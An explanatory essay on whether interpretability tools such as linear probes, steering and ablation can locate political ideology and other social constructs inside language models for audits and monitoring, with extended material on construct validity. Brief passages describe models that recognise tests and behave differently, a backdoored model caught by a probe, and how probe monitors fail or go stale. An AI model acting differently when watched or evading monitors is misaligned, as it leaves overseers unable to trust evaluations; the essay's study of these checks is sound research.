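# What locating social constructs inside language models would contribute to alignment oversight

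## What locating a social construct means and why overseers might want it

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it computes a very large number of intermediate values. Researchers have found that some of these values vary with concepts from social science, such as political ideology, persuasion, personality and moral values. Their work is part of interpretability, the study of what networks learn and how they produce their outputs. Some of these researchers propose using the findings for oversight, which means checking whether a model is fair and safe, both before its release and during use.

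*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) shows the difficulty in one small open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Tam gave the model 84 unfinished sentences, many of them political ("Abortion access in America should be..."). It completed the political ones evenly, with arguments from several sides. Tam also computed a partisan score from the model's internal numerical values, using a scale built from tweets by members of Congress, where positive numbers indicate Republican-leaning text. The average Republican tweet scored 0.080, while the model averaged 0.169 over the 84 prompts.

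The score of 0.169 is compatible with at least four explanations, and they call for quite different responses from an overseer. The model may have a political leaning that its training has hidden but that the right user could bring out. The score may pick up something else that Republican tweets have in common with the model's formal style. The zero point of a scale built on tweets may not carry over to prompts. Or the score may accurately measure something that has no effect on what the model writes.

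### What kind of thing a social construct is

A "social construct" here is a theoretical concept that nobody can observe directly and that researchers must infer from indicators. This technical sense comes from measurement in psychology and political science. For example, people infer a senator's ideology from votes, speeches and donations.

The similar phrase "socially constructed" describes where a thing comes from. Money is socially constructed because it exists only as long as people treat it as money, but people can still count it. Ideology may well be socially constructed too, but that doesn't affect whether a given score measures it.

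A social construct can't be measured directly, so a researcher needs a label (a score or category) that stands for it in the training examples. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, used DW-NOMINATE, a political-science score from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), computed by fitting a statistical model to how each member of Congress voted on each bill. They acknowledge that "political perspective" can mean several things and that they chose to use it for a position along the American liberal-conservative axis. How well a measure captures the construct it is named after is called its construct validity, which has its own body of theory.

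### From activations to a score

Most current language models are transformers, which pass a text through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In Llama 3.1 8B, each list has 4,096 numbers.

Each layer contains attention heads, units that carry information from one token's position to another. In "the senator said that she", for example, a head might bring information about "senator" to the position of "she". A second kind of unit then transforms the information at each position separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. Researchers can measure that total or the output of a single head. Llama-2-7b-chat, one of the three models that Kim and colleagues studied, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, for a total of 1,024 heads to examine.

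A linear probe turns such a list into a score. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h

where h is the activation vector and w the weight vector. Suppose the activations were only three numbers, (3, 1, 2), and the weights were (1, −1, 0). The score would be 3 − 1 + 0 = 2.

Training finds the weights that best predict the label. Kim and colleagues wrote one prompt for each of 552 politicians, asking for a statement by that person, and recorded the activations of every head. They fitted a probe to each head on half of the politicians and tested it on the other half. For the best head in Llama-2-7b-chat, the rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the unseen politicians' voting-record scores was 0.854, where 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers shuffled the scores at random among the politicians, probes reached only about 0.15. This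 control matters because a probe with so many activations to draw on can find some pattern in almost any set of labels.

A probe's weights also define a direction, a line in the space of possible activations along which the score rises. A simpler way to get a direction is to average the activations over texts that have some property and subtract the average over texts that lack it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a refusal direction, which is the mean activation over prompts that a model refuses minus the mean over matched prompts that it answers.

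Unlike both of these methods, a sparse autoencoder does not require a researcher to know in advance which concept to look for. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them. Someone then has to name each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Tam's dictionary had 32,768 features, of which 64 were active at a time. Tam named one "anti-Biden rhetoric" after reading the thirty tweets that activated it most, all on the Republican side, and presents the name as a judgement based on those tweets.

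The remaining tools change the activations instead of reading them. Steering adds a direction while the model generates text. In the three-number example, adding the weights twice gives (5, −1, 2), and the score rises from 2 to 6. Ablation takes out whatever lies along the direction:

h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

In this example, that leaves (2, 2, 2), which has a score of 0. In both cases, the model continues from the altered numbers, and the researcher compares its output with what it would have written without the change.

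### Three claims behind the word "located"

When researchers announce that they have located ideology in a model, they may mean any of three things.

In the weakest sense, locating a construct means showing that it is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict its label from the model's activations. *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes that probing measures whether information is available in a representation, but not whether the model uses it. Some of what a probe finds may be left over from earlier processing, and later layers may never use it.

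A stronger claim is that moving the activations along the direction changes the output. Kim and colleagues added multiples of their probe weights to the most predictive attention heads while three models wrote 1,134 short essays on nine policy issues. GPT-4o rated the essays for political slant, after the researchers checked its ratings against those of ten human raters. Essays tended to be rated more conservative when the researchers pushed the activations further in the conservative direction, with a correlation of 0.607 for Llama-2-7b-chat and just under 0.4 for the other two models.

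This means the direction can be used to change the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction itself. A push of this size may never occur in ordinary use, and the essays became incoherent or thin beyond the strongest setting in the experiment. Barez and colleagues add that one push can disturb several features at once, or produce the expected behaviour through a pathway that has little to do with the model's normal one.

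The strongest claim is that the representation is causally used, meaning the model relies on it to produce its output in normal operation. Ablation tests this more directly than steering because it removes something that was already there. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested for causal use in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively while a known truth probe read its activations. The researchers broke the activations into sparse autoencoder features and ranked them separately by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only two features appeared in the top 16 of both rankings.

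Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features did have a large effect on the probe's own score, so an auditor watching that score would have seen it move while most of the answers stayed the same. This is one preprint, and it tested truth rather than a social construct, using one-word answers. Still, it measures the gap between effects on a probe's score and effects on a model's answers, which most probing studies don't.

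A model can also use information that probes barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision models that count objects. Replacing middle-layer activations with those from another image changed the count, even though probes could recover little about the count from those activations. A probe that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the information is absent. The same is true of an ablation that has no effect, because a model may carry the same information in several places.

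### Who would want such readings

Overseers might want to locate social constructs inside a model because its outputs can leave out things they need to know. Barez and colleagues describe models that recognise a test and behave differently during it. They also note that two models can give identical answers by different means, one of them a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar input. A model may also have tendencies that no tester has thought to prompt for. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* reports on a method that searched for 512 concepts, including fears, moods and personas. To find "conspiracy theorist", the team compared activations on 100 prompts about conspiracies with activations on 100 others. When they strengthened the pattern they found, the model explained a famous photograph of Earth in a conspiracy theorist's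 voice. One of the researchers, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, said of such concepts that "they're not all actively exposed". The result is a lever in the sense above, because it shows what a model can produce when a pattern inside it is strengthened, but it doesn't establish what the model tends to do.

An audit examines a model at a single point in time, usually before release. To audit for political bias, an auditor would compute a score like Tam's over a fixed set of prompts and check whether the scores lean in one political direction. The developer can do this on any of its models. Outsiders need the model's weights (its learned parameters), which Tam notes they do not have for most commercial systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Independent auditors can therefore examine the internals only of open models, unless a developer gives them access.

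A monitor checks conversations as they happen, so whoever runs the model has to operate it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a design in which a probe scores the activations of a conversation, and a score above a set threshold triggers a measure against misuse in place of the normal reply. Probes are appealing largely because of their low cost, since the model already produces the activations. By the paper's estimate, its probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having another language model read the text. Passing uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to such a model lowered the error rate further, though with wide error bars. A monitor for manipulative persuasion could use the same design, with a probe trained to detect that instead.

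Checks on value-laden reasoning are the least developed of the proposed uses. The likely users, developers' own alignment researchers, would read which moral considerations are active inside a model while it works through, for example, a question about medical triage. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) lists value attribution (finding which value system influenced an answer), conflict detection (noticing when incompatible values are active together) and auditing for systematic preference among moral frameworks. Value attribution needs the strongest of the three claims from the start, because saying that a value system influenced an answer is a causal claim.

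### The argument in six premises

The case for trusting an internal reading of a social construct rests on six premises.

1. **The label measures the construct.** A voting score stands for ideology, but party discipline also shapes votes. A probe trained on the score learns whatever mixture the score contains.
2. **The model represents the construct.** It might have only something narrower. Kim and colleagues raise this worry about their own result: their prompts contained little besides a politician's name, so the model could have memorised the published scores.
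3. **The probe tracks the construct and not a correlate.** In Tam's model, the feature that added most to the partisan score responded to numbered points and cited sources, a format that happened to be more Republican in the tweets.
4. **The model uses what the probe reads.** When Tam steered that model along features for partisan policy content, the score moved and the text stayed balanced.
5. **The reading adds to what behaviour shows.** Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents with tools for reading activations predicted a model's behaviour no better than agents with only the transcripts.
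6. **The reading holds in new settings and after further training.** A probe trained at one stage of a model's training gets worse when researchers apply it at another. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which examines what it takes to turn a probe's score into a justified alarm, treats monitors that go stale after a model update as a separate problem from accuracy.

Someone who is 80% sure of each of the six premises, and treats them as independent, should be about 26% sure that all six are true. The premises are surely not independent, and a premise can fail only in part, so the figure only illustrates why readers shouldn't judge the argument by its best-supported step.

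Not every use needs every premise, and a monitor can most easily do without the fourth. Barez and colleagues describe a probe that detected when a hidden trigger had switched a deliberately compromised model to harmful behaviour, with an AUROC above 99%. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one.) Nobody had to show that the model used the direction the probe read, because a reliable sign of trouble was enough. A monitor that sends suspicious conversations to a human reviewer can also rely on a correlate of the construct, provided the two keep occurring together, though the sixth premise then matters more. A high AUROC does not establish that they will. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* cites a monitor with an AUROC of 0.998 and cautions that such a figure need not mean the monitor has identified malicious content.

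Concluding from an audit that "this model has no political lean" requires far more. All six premises must hold, and the direction tested must be the only one that matters, but a model may represent one concept in several places. Barez and colleagues accept probes for triage and for finding out whether sensitive information is present, but they list evaluating a model's alignment or safety among the inappropriate uses.

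The first premise is the only one that experiments on the network cannot repair. A probe trained on a poor label will often predict that label very well in new examples, so its accuracy will look like success.

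## Whether the label measures the construct

Researchers can't test a label against its construct the way they test a probe's predictions against the label, because nobody can observe the construct. Psychologists have worked on this problem since at least the 1930s, and political scientists later framed it in a way that suits ideology well.

### From a concept to a score

In *Measurement Validity* (2001), the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier separated disputes about what a concept means from disputes about how well someone has measured it. Their framework has four levels. For ideology, these might be:

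1. The background concept is everything people mean by "ideology", including opinions on tax or abortion, loyalty to a political camp, and how closely a person's opinions fit together.
2. The systematized concept is one explicit definition picked from all of that, such as a lawmaker's position on the liberal-conservative axis in American politics.
3. The indicators are observable facts that the definition ties to the concept, plus a procedure for combining them. Here they are votes on bills and a statistical model of those votes.
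4. The scores are the results for particular cases, with one number for each lawmaker.

*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) describes validity problems as slippage between these levels. A probe adds another step, because a researcher labels prompts with the scores and trains the probe to reproduce them. Any earlier slippage therefore carries over to the probe.

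In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapt the framework to generative AI, using text that demeans social groups as their main example. They turn a broad definition into a list of linguistic patterns, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease, then have people count them in a system's outputs. An overseer who sees only the final number can't distinguish a flaw in the definition, such as a list that leaves out slurs, from a flaw in the instrument, such as a software bug that drops one pattern from the total.

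According to Wallach and colleagues, machine learning researchers often appear to go directly from a broad concept to an instrument for measuring it. Two widely used tests for stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, define a stereotype only in general terms. The crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves, for example, whether a true generalisation counts as a stereotype.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) had already brought measurement theory into the debate about unfair algorithms. One of its examples is the models used in American healthcare to select patients for extra support programmes. These programmes were meant for patients with the greatest need for care, but many of the models used the cost of care as the label. A patient with worse access to doctors will have cost less than an equally ill patient with better access. In one such model,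 only 18% of the selected patients were Black. Predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed this, because the mistake was using cost to measure need.

### Kinds of evidence

Jacobs and Wallach treat construct validity as a matter of degree, supported by several kinds of evidence. The table lists five kinds, with a possible test of each for a probe presented as a measure of political ideology.

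| Validity | What it asks | A test for an ideology probe |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the measure cover everything in the definition, and nothing else? | Ask political scientists which policy areas the definition includes. Check that the probe separates liberal from conservative statements in each one. |
| Convergent | Does it agree with established measures of the same construct? | Have experts place lawmakers on the axis after reading their speeches, and correlate the placements with the probe's scores. |
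| Discriminant | Does it differ from measures of other constructs as much as it should? | Rewrite statements in an angrier or more formal tone without changing the policy position. The scores should barely move. |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that played no part in building it? | Check whether the scores predict which advocacy groups endorse each lawmaker. |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on it? | Let developers adjust a test model to satisfy the probe. Have reviewers with different politics compare its answers before and after. |

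Jacobs and Wallach warn that convergent evidence can produce "a false sense of security" if the measure used for comparison is poorly validated. For example, a second ideology score computed from the same congressional votes would agree closely with the first and share its faults. Ratings of news outlets, which Kim and colleagues used as an additional check on their probes, are better evidence because they don't come from those votes.

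A probe has predictive validity if it predicts facts outside the label, such as endorsements. This is easy to confuse with accuracy on held-out examples. Predicting the voting scores of politicians it was not trained on shows only that the probe can reproduce the label for new people.

Discriminant validity is where a high accuracy figure can mislead most. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a short proof. Applied to ideology, let T be 1 for a conservative text and 0 for a liberal one, and let N be 1 for an angry text and 0 for a calm one. Now compare two scores:

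s₁ = T

s₂ = T + 0.5N

Under s₂, conservative texts score 1 or 1.5 and liberal texts score 0 or 0.5. Every conservative text still ranks above every liberal one, so both scores have a perfect AUROC of 1. But making a text angrier raises s₂ by half a point and does not change s₁. An auditor who compared only the AUROCs would consider the two scores equally good.

Klein found similar differences in real probes. When the training data linked occupation with gender, probes that were about equally accurate at telling surgeons' biographies from nurses' differed widely in how strongly they responded to gender. In one model, changing only the subject's gender moved their scores by 9% to 42% of the gap between the two occupations. *Probing the Probes* (2025) gives another reason not to rely on accuracy. Across 148 concepts, probes trained without any examples of the target concept still averaged 74%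 accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes.

### The proxy presumption

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Proxy Presumption* that much of the research on measuring social concepts in text skips this kind of testing. A researcher computes a convenient quantity from a model's numerical representations of texts, often the distance between two of them, and names it after a social concept, such as "novelty" or "bias". The paper calls this unsupported step from quantity to concept the proxy presumption.

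Part of their argument is mathematical. Suppose that two hidden factors shape a set of texts, ideology (c) and formality (z), and that the two are independent and follow standard bell curves. Now define two new factors:

a = (c + z)/√2

b = (c − z)/√2

Like c and z, a and b are independent and follow standard bell curves, and a model built on either pair can generate exactly the same texts. So unlabelled text alone can't show which pair is right. A factor that a researcher labels ideology may be an even mixture of ideology and formality.

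This result applies to methods that learn without labels, and it assumes that the factors are normally distributed. A sparse autoencoder instead assumes that few features are active at once, which can rule out many such mixtures but doesn't guarantee that a feature matches any concept in social science. A probe avoids this problem by using labels to choose a direction, but the direction then depends on what the labels measure. Training will favour a mixture of ideology and formality if the mixture predicts the label better than ideology alone does.

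Li and colleagues propose a validation procedure in three phases. First, the researcher defines the construct, lists the attributes that might contaminate its measurement, and collects texts that experts agree are high, low or borderline. Experts then look at how the measure ranks these texts and what seems to drive the scores.

In the second phase, the researcher designs the instrument to reduce contamination. Names can be replaced with placeholders, or texts rewritten in a standard style. The paper also suggests having a language model rewrite each text without the construct but with everything else left in place, and subtracting the score of the rewritten version:

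adjusted score = score of the original − score of the neutral version

The neutral version of a speech on immigration would cover the same subject without taking a side. Using this version could remove the part of an ideology score that comes from the topic, if the rewrite changes nothing else.

The third phase is a report made up of "validity cards". One card covers stability, meaning whether small, reasonable changes in the method change the result. (Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher whom a statistical model rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.) Other cards cover convergent evidence, whether the measure separates groups known to differ, and whether it predicts outside outcomes. Li and colleagues consider one card the most diagnostic. It covers how much of the score the researcher could predict from topic, length and style alone, and whether the score helps to predict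 an independent human label after accounting for them.

They tried the stability and contamination cards on a score for gratitude in Reddit comments. The score was stable, but word frequencies, used to represent topic, explained about 78% of its variation, while length and style explained about 2%. Adding the score to these features raised the AUROC for predicting the human label from 0.966 to 0.983.

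The 78% is less damning than it looks, because the comments that the researchers list as clear cases of gratitude include "Thanks!!" and "Thank you!". A method that treats the word "thanks" as a topic will count much of the construct as contamination. Ideology would raise the same difficulty. If conservatives talk about border security more often, a probe that responds to the subject may be picking up part of their ideology or only a correlate of it. Researchers have to define whether such words and subjects are part of the construct before the regression can be informative.

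Li and colleagues also coded 17 influential papers that propose measures of social constructs. Eleven met their standard for reliability, but only one met their standard for convergent validity, and none met their standard for discriminant validity. They coded only what the papers reported, so they may have missed checks that were run but not reported. They suggest that independent raters repeat the coding in future work.

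### Accuracy covers only one of two links

A probe that predicts a voting score well can be said to predict ideology only if the score measures ideology. Probing experiments test how well the probe predicts the label, in this case the voting score. Showing that the label measures the construct, in this case ideology, requires the kinds of evidence described above.

Suppose that the probe correlates with the label at 0.85 and the label correlates with the construct at 0.70. The correlation between the probe and the construct could then be anywhere from about 0.22 to 0.97, and need not equal the product of the first two correlations, 0.595.

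To see why, put the probe's score (P), the label (L) and the construct (C) on a common scale, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then split P and C into a part that follows the label and a remainder:

P = 0.85L + e

C = 0.70L + u

Here e is whatever the probe picks up that isn't in the label, and u is whatever the label misses about the construct. Neither correlates with L. Their variances are what remains after subtracting the part that follows the label:

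variance of e = 1 − 0.85² = 0.2775

variance of u = 1 − 0.70² = 0.51

The correlation between probe and construct is therefore:

correlation(P, C) = 0.85 × 0.70 + covariance(e, u)

A covariance can't be larger in size than the product of the two standard deviations, which is √(0.2775 × 0.51), or about 0.376. So the correlation lies between 0.595 − 0.376 and 0.595 + 0.376, or roughly 0.22 and 0.97. The same steps give the general formula, with r₁ as the correlation between probe and label and r₂ as the correlation between label and construct:

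r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

The simple product is right only if e and u are uncorrelated. At the top of the range, the probe departs from the label exactly where the label is wrong. This could happen in part if party discipline hides a lawmaker's moderate views in the votes, but the language model has learned about those views from interviews. The probe would then be a better measure than the label it was trained on. At the bottom, the probe departs from the label in the opposite direction to the correction the label needs.

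Greater accuracy can't solve the problem. If the probe's correlation with the label rose to 0.95, its correlation with the construct could be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.89, a narrower range with a higher minimum but a lower maximum. A probe that reproduced the label perfectly would correlate with the construct at 0.70, as the label does. If the label's correlation with the construct were only 0.50, a probe that correlated with the label at 0.85 might have no correlation with the construct.

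The 0.70 is made up for the example. Nobody can compute a real figure for ideology without a way to observe it, so a researcher can only estimate how well the label measures ideology and explain the basis for the estimate.

### Votes, party membership and donations

Voting scores are probably the best of the three labels considered here. They come from many decisions by each lawmaker, and political scientists have studied them for decades. Kim and colleagues call DW-NOMINATE a "widely used and validated measure". But its statistical method only finds the dimensions that best account for the votes, and political scientists then interpret the first dimension as running from liberal to conservative. If a left-wing member votes against her own party's bill because it doesn't go far enough, she casts the same "nay" as a conservative, and the method may place her closer to the centre.

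DW-NOMINATE is also difficult to apply to language models because political scientists validated it for lawmakers, and a language model has no voting record. Wallach and colleagues argue that researchers need to re-examine an instrument's validity whenever they use it in a new context. The rubric in *The Proxy Presumption* gives correlation with DW-NOMINATE as an example of strong convergent evidence for an ideology measure. That makes sense for an independently developed measure, but a probe trained on DW-NOMINATE scores was fitted to match them, so the correlation is not independent evidence that the probe measures ideology.

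Party membership is a nearly perfect label if "partisanship" just means belonging to a party. It is much weaker if partisanship means how strongly someone is attached to their party, because lukewarm and devoted members get the same label. It is weaker still as a label for individual texts. A Republican senator's condolence message after a flood gets the same label as her attack on a Democratic budget, so a probe may detect what kind of person wrote a text instead of how partisan the text is.

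In a voting-score experiment, a probe can also appear to measure ideology when it detects only party. If two parties were of equal size and their members' scores didn't overlap, which is roughly true of recent Congresses, a probe that detected only party would have a rank correlation with the voting score of √3/2, or about 0.87. The best probe for Llama-2-7b-chat reached 0.854. That probe may have detected more than party, but the overall correlation isn't enough to tell. Researchers would have to check whether it also ranks members correctly within each party.

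Donation is the weakest label of the three. In some persuasion experiments, one person tries to convince another to give to charity, and the researchers record whether the second person donates. Donations are easy to observe, but they don't show whether the conversation changed what the person would have done. Suppose 40 out of 100 people would donate without being asked, 55 donate after the conversation, and the conversation puts nobody off. Then only 15 of the 55 donors, or 27%, were persuaded. If a probe were trained on these conversations to recognise "successful persuasion", most of its positive examples would come from people who were going to give anyway.

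A control group could reveal the average effect of the conversations, but not which individuals had changed their minds. An honest appeal and a manipulative one also get the same label if both lead to a donation. Human annotators could label the persuader's tactics instead, if they can agree on what the tactics are.

### When experts disagree about the definition

Better data won't settle every dispute about a label. Jacobs and Wallach describe fairness as an "essentially contested" construct, meaning that people understand it in several ways that may conflict. Their example is COMPAS, a system that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Angwin and colleagues showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, the company that developed it, replied that defendants with a high-risk rating were equally likely to reoffend whatever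 their race. Later work showed that a system like COMPAS can't be fair in both senses when the two groups reoffend at different rates. Jacobs and Wallach argue that this seemingly mathematical disagreement was about which idea of fairness to uphold.

Manipulation raises the same kind of problem. Suppose a chatbot uses true facts about a hungry child to make someone feel guilty enough to donate. This isn't manipulation if the definition requires deception, but it may be if the definition covers any attempt to bypass a person's judgement. Two careful annotators could disagree about the label without either making a mistake. A majority vote would produce a single label, but a probe trained on those labels would learn a mixture of the two definitions, and its score wouldn't clearly measure either one.

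Looking back on the work with Collier, Adcock still holds that no definition of a political concept is inherently right, and that researchers should justify their choice by the goals and context of their research. This is sensible advice in political science but harder to follow in oversight, where the people involved may have different goals. A developer may prefer a narrow definition of manipulation that its model can easily avoid meeting, while a consumer group may want a broad one. Adcock also discusses an objection from Frederic Schaffer, who studies how people use political concepts. Schaffer argues that choosing definitions to suit the research favours the meanings that matter to the researcher over those that matter to the people being studied.

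Wallach and colleagues propose agreeing on the definition in a separate step, before anyone builds an instrument, so that people without technical training can take part. If people can't agree, an overseer could train a separate probe for each definition. If all the probes lead to the same decision about a model, the dispute may not matter much. Otherwise, the overseer at least knows that the decision depends on a choice of values.

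### When prediction is enough

Some would reply that an instrument only needs to predict something of concern, and that it doesn't matter what it "really" measures. This idea has a long history in psychology. *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* quotes Bingham's 1937 definition of a test's validity as its correlation with another objective measure of the same thing.

This is a good reply when overseers can observe the outcome they care about. A hospital planning its budget can use a model that predicts the cost of care without knowing whether cost reflects need. The same model becomes a problem when the hospital uses it to decide who needs help.

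A company could train a monitor to predict which sales conversations will end in a refund request. It would need no theory of manipulation, as long as it kept checking the predictions against new requests. If the company said the monitor detects manipulation, it would be making a claim about the construct. Customers who were manipulated but never requested a refund would wrongly count as not manipulated.

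Correlation with human judgements doesn't always show that a label measures the construct. Li and colleagues point out that a toxicity classifier may agree with human raters partly because both wrongly treat African American dialect as toxic. The classifier works for predicting what the raters will say, but if the aim is to protect people from toxic language, the agreement hides a shared error.

Audits for political bias rarely have an outcome as clear as a refund request. An auditor could train a probe to predict whether readers from both parties will find an answer slanted, then test it on new readers. If its predictions held up, the probe would support a claim about how readers are likely to react, which may be all some developers want to know. It would not show that the answer was politically neutral, because readers can agree about an answer and still share a mistaken view of the issue.

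## Political ideology as a test of what counts as located

An overseer who accepts the voting score as a label for ideology still has to determine whether a model represents ideology and whether it uses that representation when it writes. The experiments by Kim and colleagues provide evidence on both questions. Later studies have tried the same kind of direction on new tasks, split the left-right axis into several axes, and changed the political role the model plays.

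### What goes into the voting score

DW-NOMINATE starts from a table that records each lawmaker's vote on each bill as yea, nay or abstain. A statistical model gives a position on a scale to every lawmaker and to the two possible outcomes of every bill. The closer an outcome is to a lawmaker, the more likely the lawmaker is to vote for it under the model. For example, if a lawmaker is at 0.4, a bill's passage is at 0.6 and its defeat is at −0.2, then passage is 0.2 away and defeat is 0.6 away, so the model predicts a yea. Fitting the model means adjusting these positions until the predicted votes match the real ones as well as possible.

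This calculation does not use the text of bills or anything lawmakers have said. The full score has more than one dimension, but the researchers used only the first. In the slides for a talk on the paper, Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that this dimension explains 83% of the variation in congressional voting.

### Reading ideology from a name

The 552 politicians were the president and the members of the 116th Congress, which sat from 2019 to 2021. Kim and colleagues chose this Congress because it ended before the cutoff of Llama 2's training data. Each prompt began the answer with "In 2019, [name] said that", so the probe's only input was what the model computed from a name, a year and the information that the person was an American politician.

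In Llama-2-7b-chat, each attention head produces 128 numbers, so each probe had 128 weights to fit on 276 politicians. Ordinary regression would fit many quirks of those particular people. Ridge regression limits this by adding a penalty for large weights:

loss = Σ (y − w · x)² + λ‖w‖²

Here y is a politician's voting score, x is the head's activations, w is the weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best head reached a rank correlation of 0.818 on unseen politicians without the penalty and 0.854 with λ at 1. The best heads in Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b reached 0.846 and 0.861. Many heads in the middle layers came close to these figures, and averaging the predictions of the 32 best heads raised the correlation to between 0.864 and 0.885.

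The researchers then tested whether curves would fit better than straight lines. Small neural networks, which can fit curves, did about as well as the linear probes, scoring 0.855, 0.838 and 0.872.

They also tried to predict distorted versions of the score, to check whether the activations held enough information to fit any systematic label. One version replaced each score y with sin(10y), which rises and falls several times along the scale. Another used y³, which keeps the order but changes the spacing. For Llama-2-7b-chat, the R² (the share of variation in the label that the probe accounts for) was 0.82 for the original score, 0.61 for the cubed score and 0.30 for the sine version.

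This pattern looks like evidence for a finely graded scale, but a probe that detected only party could produce something similar. Suppose half the politicians are Republicans with scores spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.7, and half are Democrats spread evenly from −0.7 to −0.2. The party-only probe would predict the party average for everyone. Because the parties mirror each other, its R² is the square of the party average divided by the average squared score:

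original score: 0.45² / 0.223 ≈ 0.91

cubed score: 0.119² / 0.0235 ≈ 0.60

The sine version would give about 0.13. So the distorted labels show that the probes can't fit every set of labels, but not that they rank politicians correctly within a party.

A more informative check used 400 news outlets rated for slant by Ad Fontes Media, a company whose politically balanced panels of analysts score individual articles. The researchers put the outlets' names into similar prompts and applied the probes trained on politicians without retraining them. The predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.798, 0.764 and 0.720. Outlets have no voting scores, so the probes can't have relied only on memorised scores. They may still have picked up reputation, since plenty of text describes both Fox News and Senator Rand Paul as conservative.

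Essays that name no politician are better evidence against that explanation. When the models wrote about immigration or abortion, the readings moved towards the liberal end during liberal arguments and towards the conservative end during conservative ones. The researchers showed examples of this and left a systematic evaluation to future work.

A reading of zero may not mean that a text is politically neutral. Across those essays, 90 per model with no political role in the prompt, the average reading was slightly conservative: 0.054 for Llama, 0.143 for Mistral and 0.048 for Vicuna. Yet in the steering experiment, GPT-4o rated the unsteered text of all three models as leaning liberal. The prompts differed, so the results don't strictly conflict. But an auditor who treated zero as neutral could have reached the opposite conclusion from one who read the text.

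### Pushing the model left and right

To steer, the researchers changed the activations x of each chosen head at every token:

x′ = x + α σ w

Here w is the probe's weights, σ is the typical spread of the head's activations and α is the strength, from −30 (liberal) to 30 (conservative). Pushing more heads at once, from 16 up to 96, had a larger effect. Steering was most reliable on immigration and abortion and less so on free speech and trust in science. The results were sometimes politically incoherent. At a strength of 20, Llama's statement on same-sex marriage supported everyone's right to marry a person of their choice, then defined marriage as between a man and a woman.

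Steering also worked on two events after Llama 2's training cutoff, an American law on nuclear energy and the 2023 car workers' strike. The model received a neutral summary of each. Over 21 essays per event, the correlation between steering strength and rated slant was 0.48 for the law and 0.47 for the strike. The model supported the nuclear law for the sake of the climate and disadvantaged communities when steered left, and as a way to depend less on Russia and China when steered right. These results make it unlikely that the direction only triggers memorised slogans.

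In an experiment in the paper's appendix, pushing heads in layers 1 to 21 of Llama-2-7b-chat changed the slant of the essays, with a correlation of 0.540. Pushing heads in layers 22 to 32 had no measurable effect (−0.022), yet some of these later heads predict ideology very well. One in layer 26 predicts voting scores at 0.840, the seventh-best result among all 1,024 heads. An auditor who chose a head by its accuracy could therefore easily pick one that doesn't change the text when pushed.

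### Why successful steering does not show normal use

Steering a language model can change its output without showing how the model normally produces that output, just as pushing a car can move it without showing how the car normally moves.

Suppose a later layer computes how conservative a text will be from the first of two activations and ignores the second:

slant = v · h, with v = (1, 0)

In the probe's training data, the second activation also happens to vary with the label, perhaps because it tracks formality. The fitted weights are w = (0.6, 0.8), so the probe gives an ordinary text with activations (0, 2) a score of 1.6, although its slant is 0. The experiment still looks like a clear success, because adding 5w shifts the activations by (3, 4) and raises the slant by 3, and doubling the shift doubles the effect.

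Steering can work even if the probe's direction only partly overlaps with whatever the model really uses. To show that the model normally uses the probe's direction, a researcher has to show that variation along it in ordinary texts affects the output. Comparing the steering effect with that of equally large changes in random directions would help rule out a general disturbance, but it wouldn't establish normal use, because w in the example would have a larger effect than most random directions.

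The size of the push is another reason for caution. At strengths above 30, GPT-4o judged fewer than 40% of each model's essays coherent. The method also pushes dozens of heads the same way at every token.

In a better test, researchers would prompt the model for a statement by a conservative senator and replace only the part of the activations that lies along the direction with the value it takes for a liberal senator. This keeps the change within the range that the model produces by itself. If the statement turned liberal, that would be good evidence that the model uses the direction to produce it, at least when speaking for a named politician. If it stayed conservative, the model would have to be using something else, possibly a second copy of the same information. The main experiments of Kim and colleagues include neither this replacement nor an ablation, so they don't test whether the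 model uses the direction. The same question arises for *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), which steers a model along a partisan direction.

### The same directions in other political tasks

If a model has one general representation of ideology, moving along it should affect any task that depends on ideology. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, tested this with the same probing method in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. (The "7B" stands for seven billion learned parameters.)

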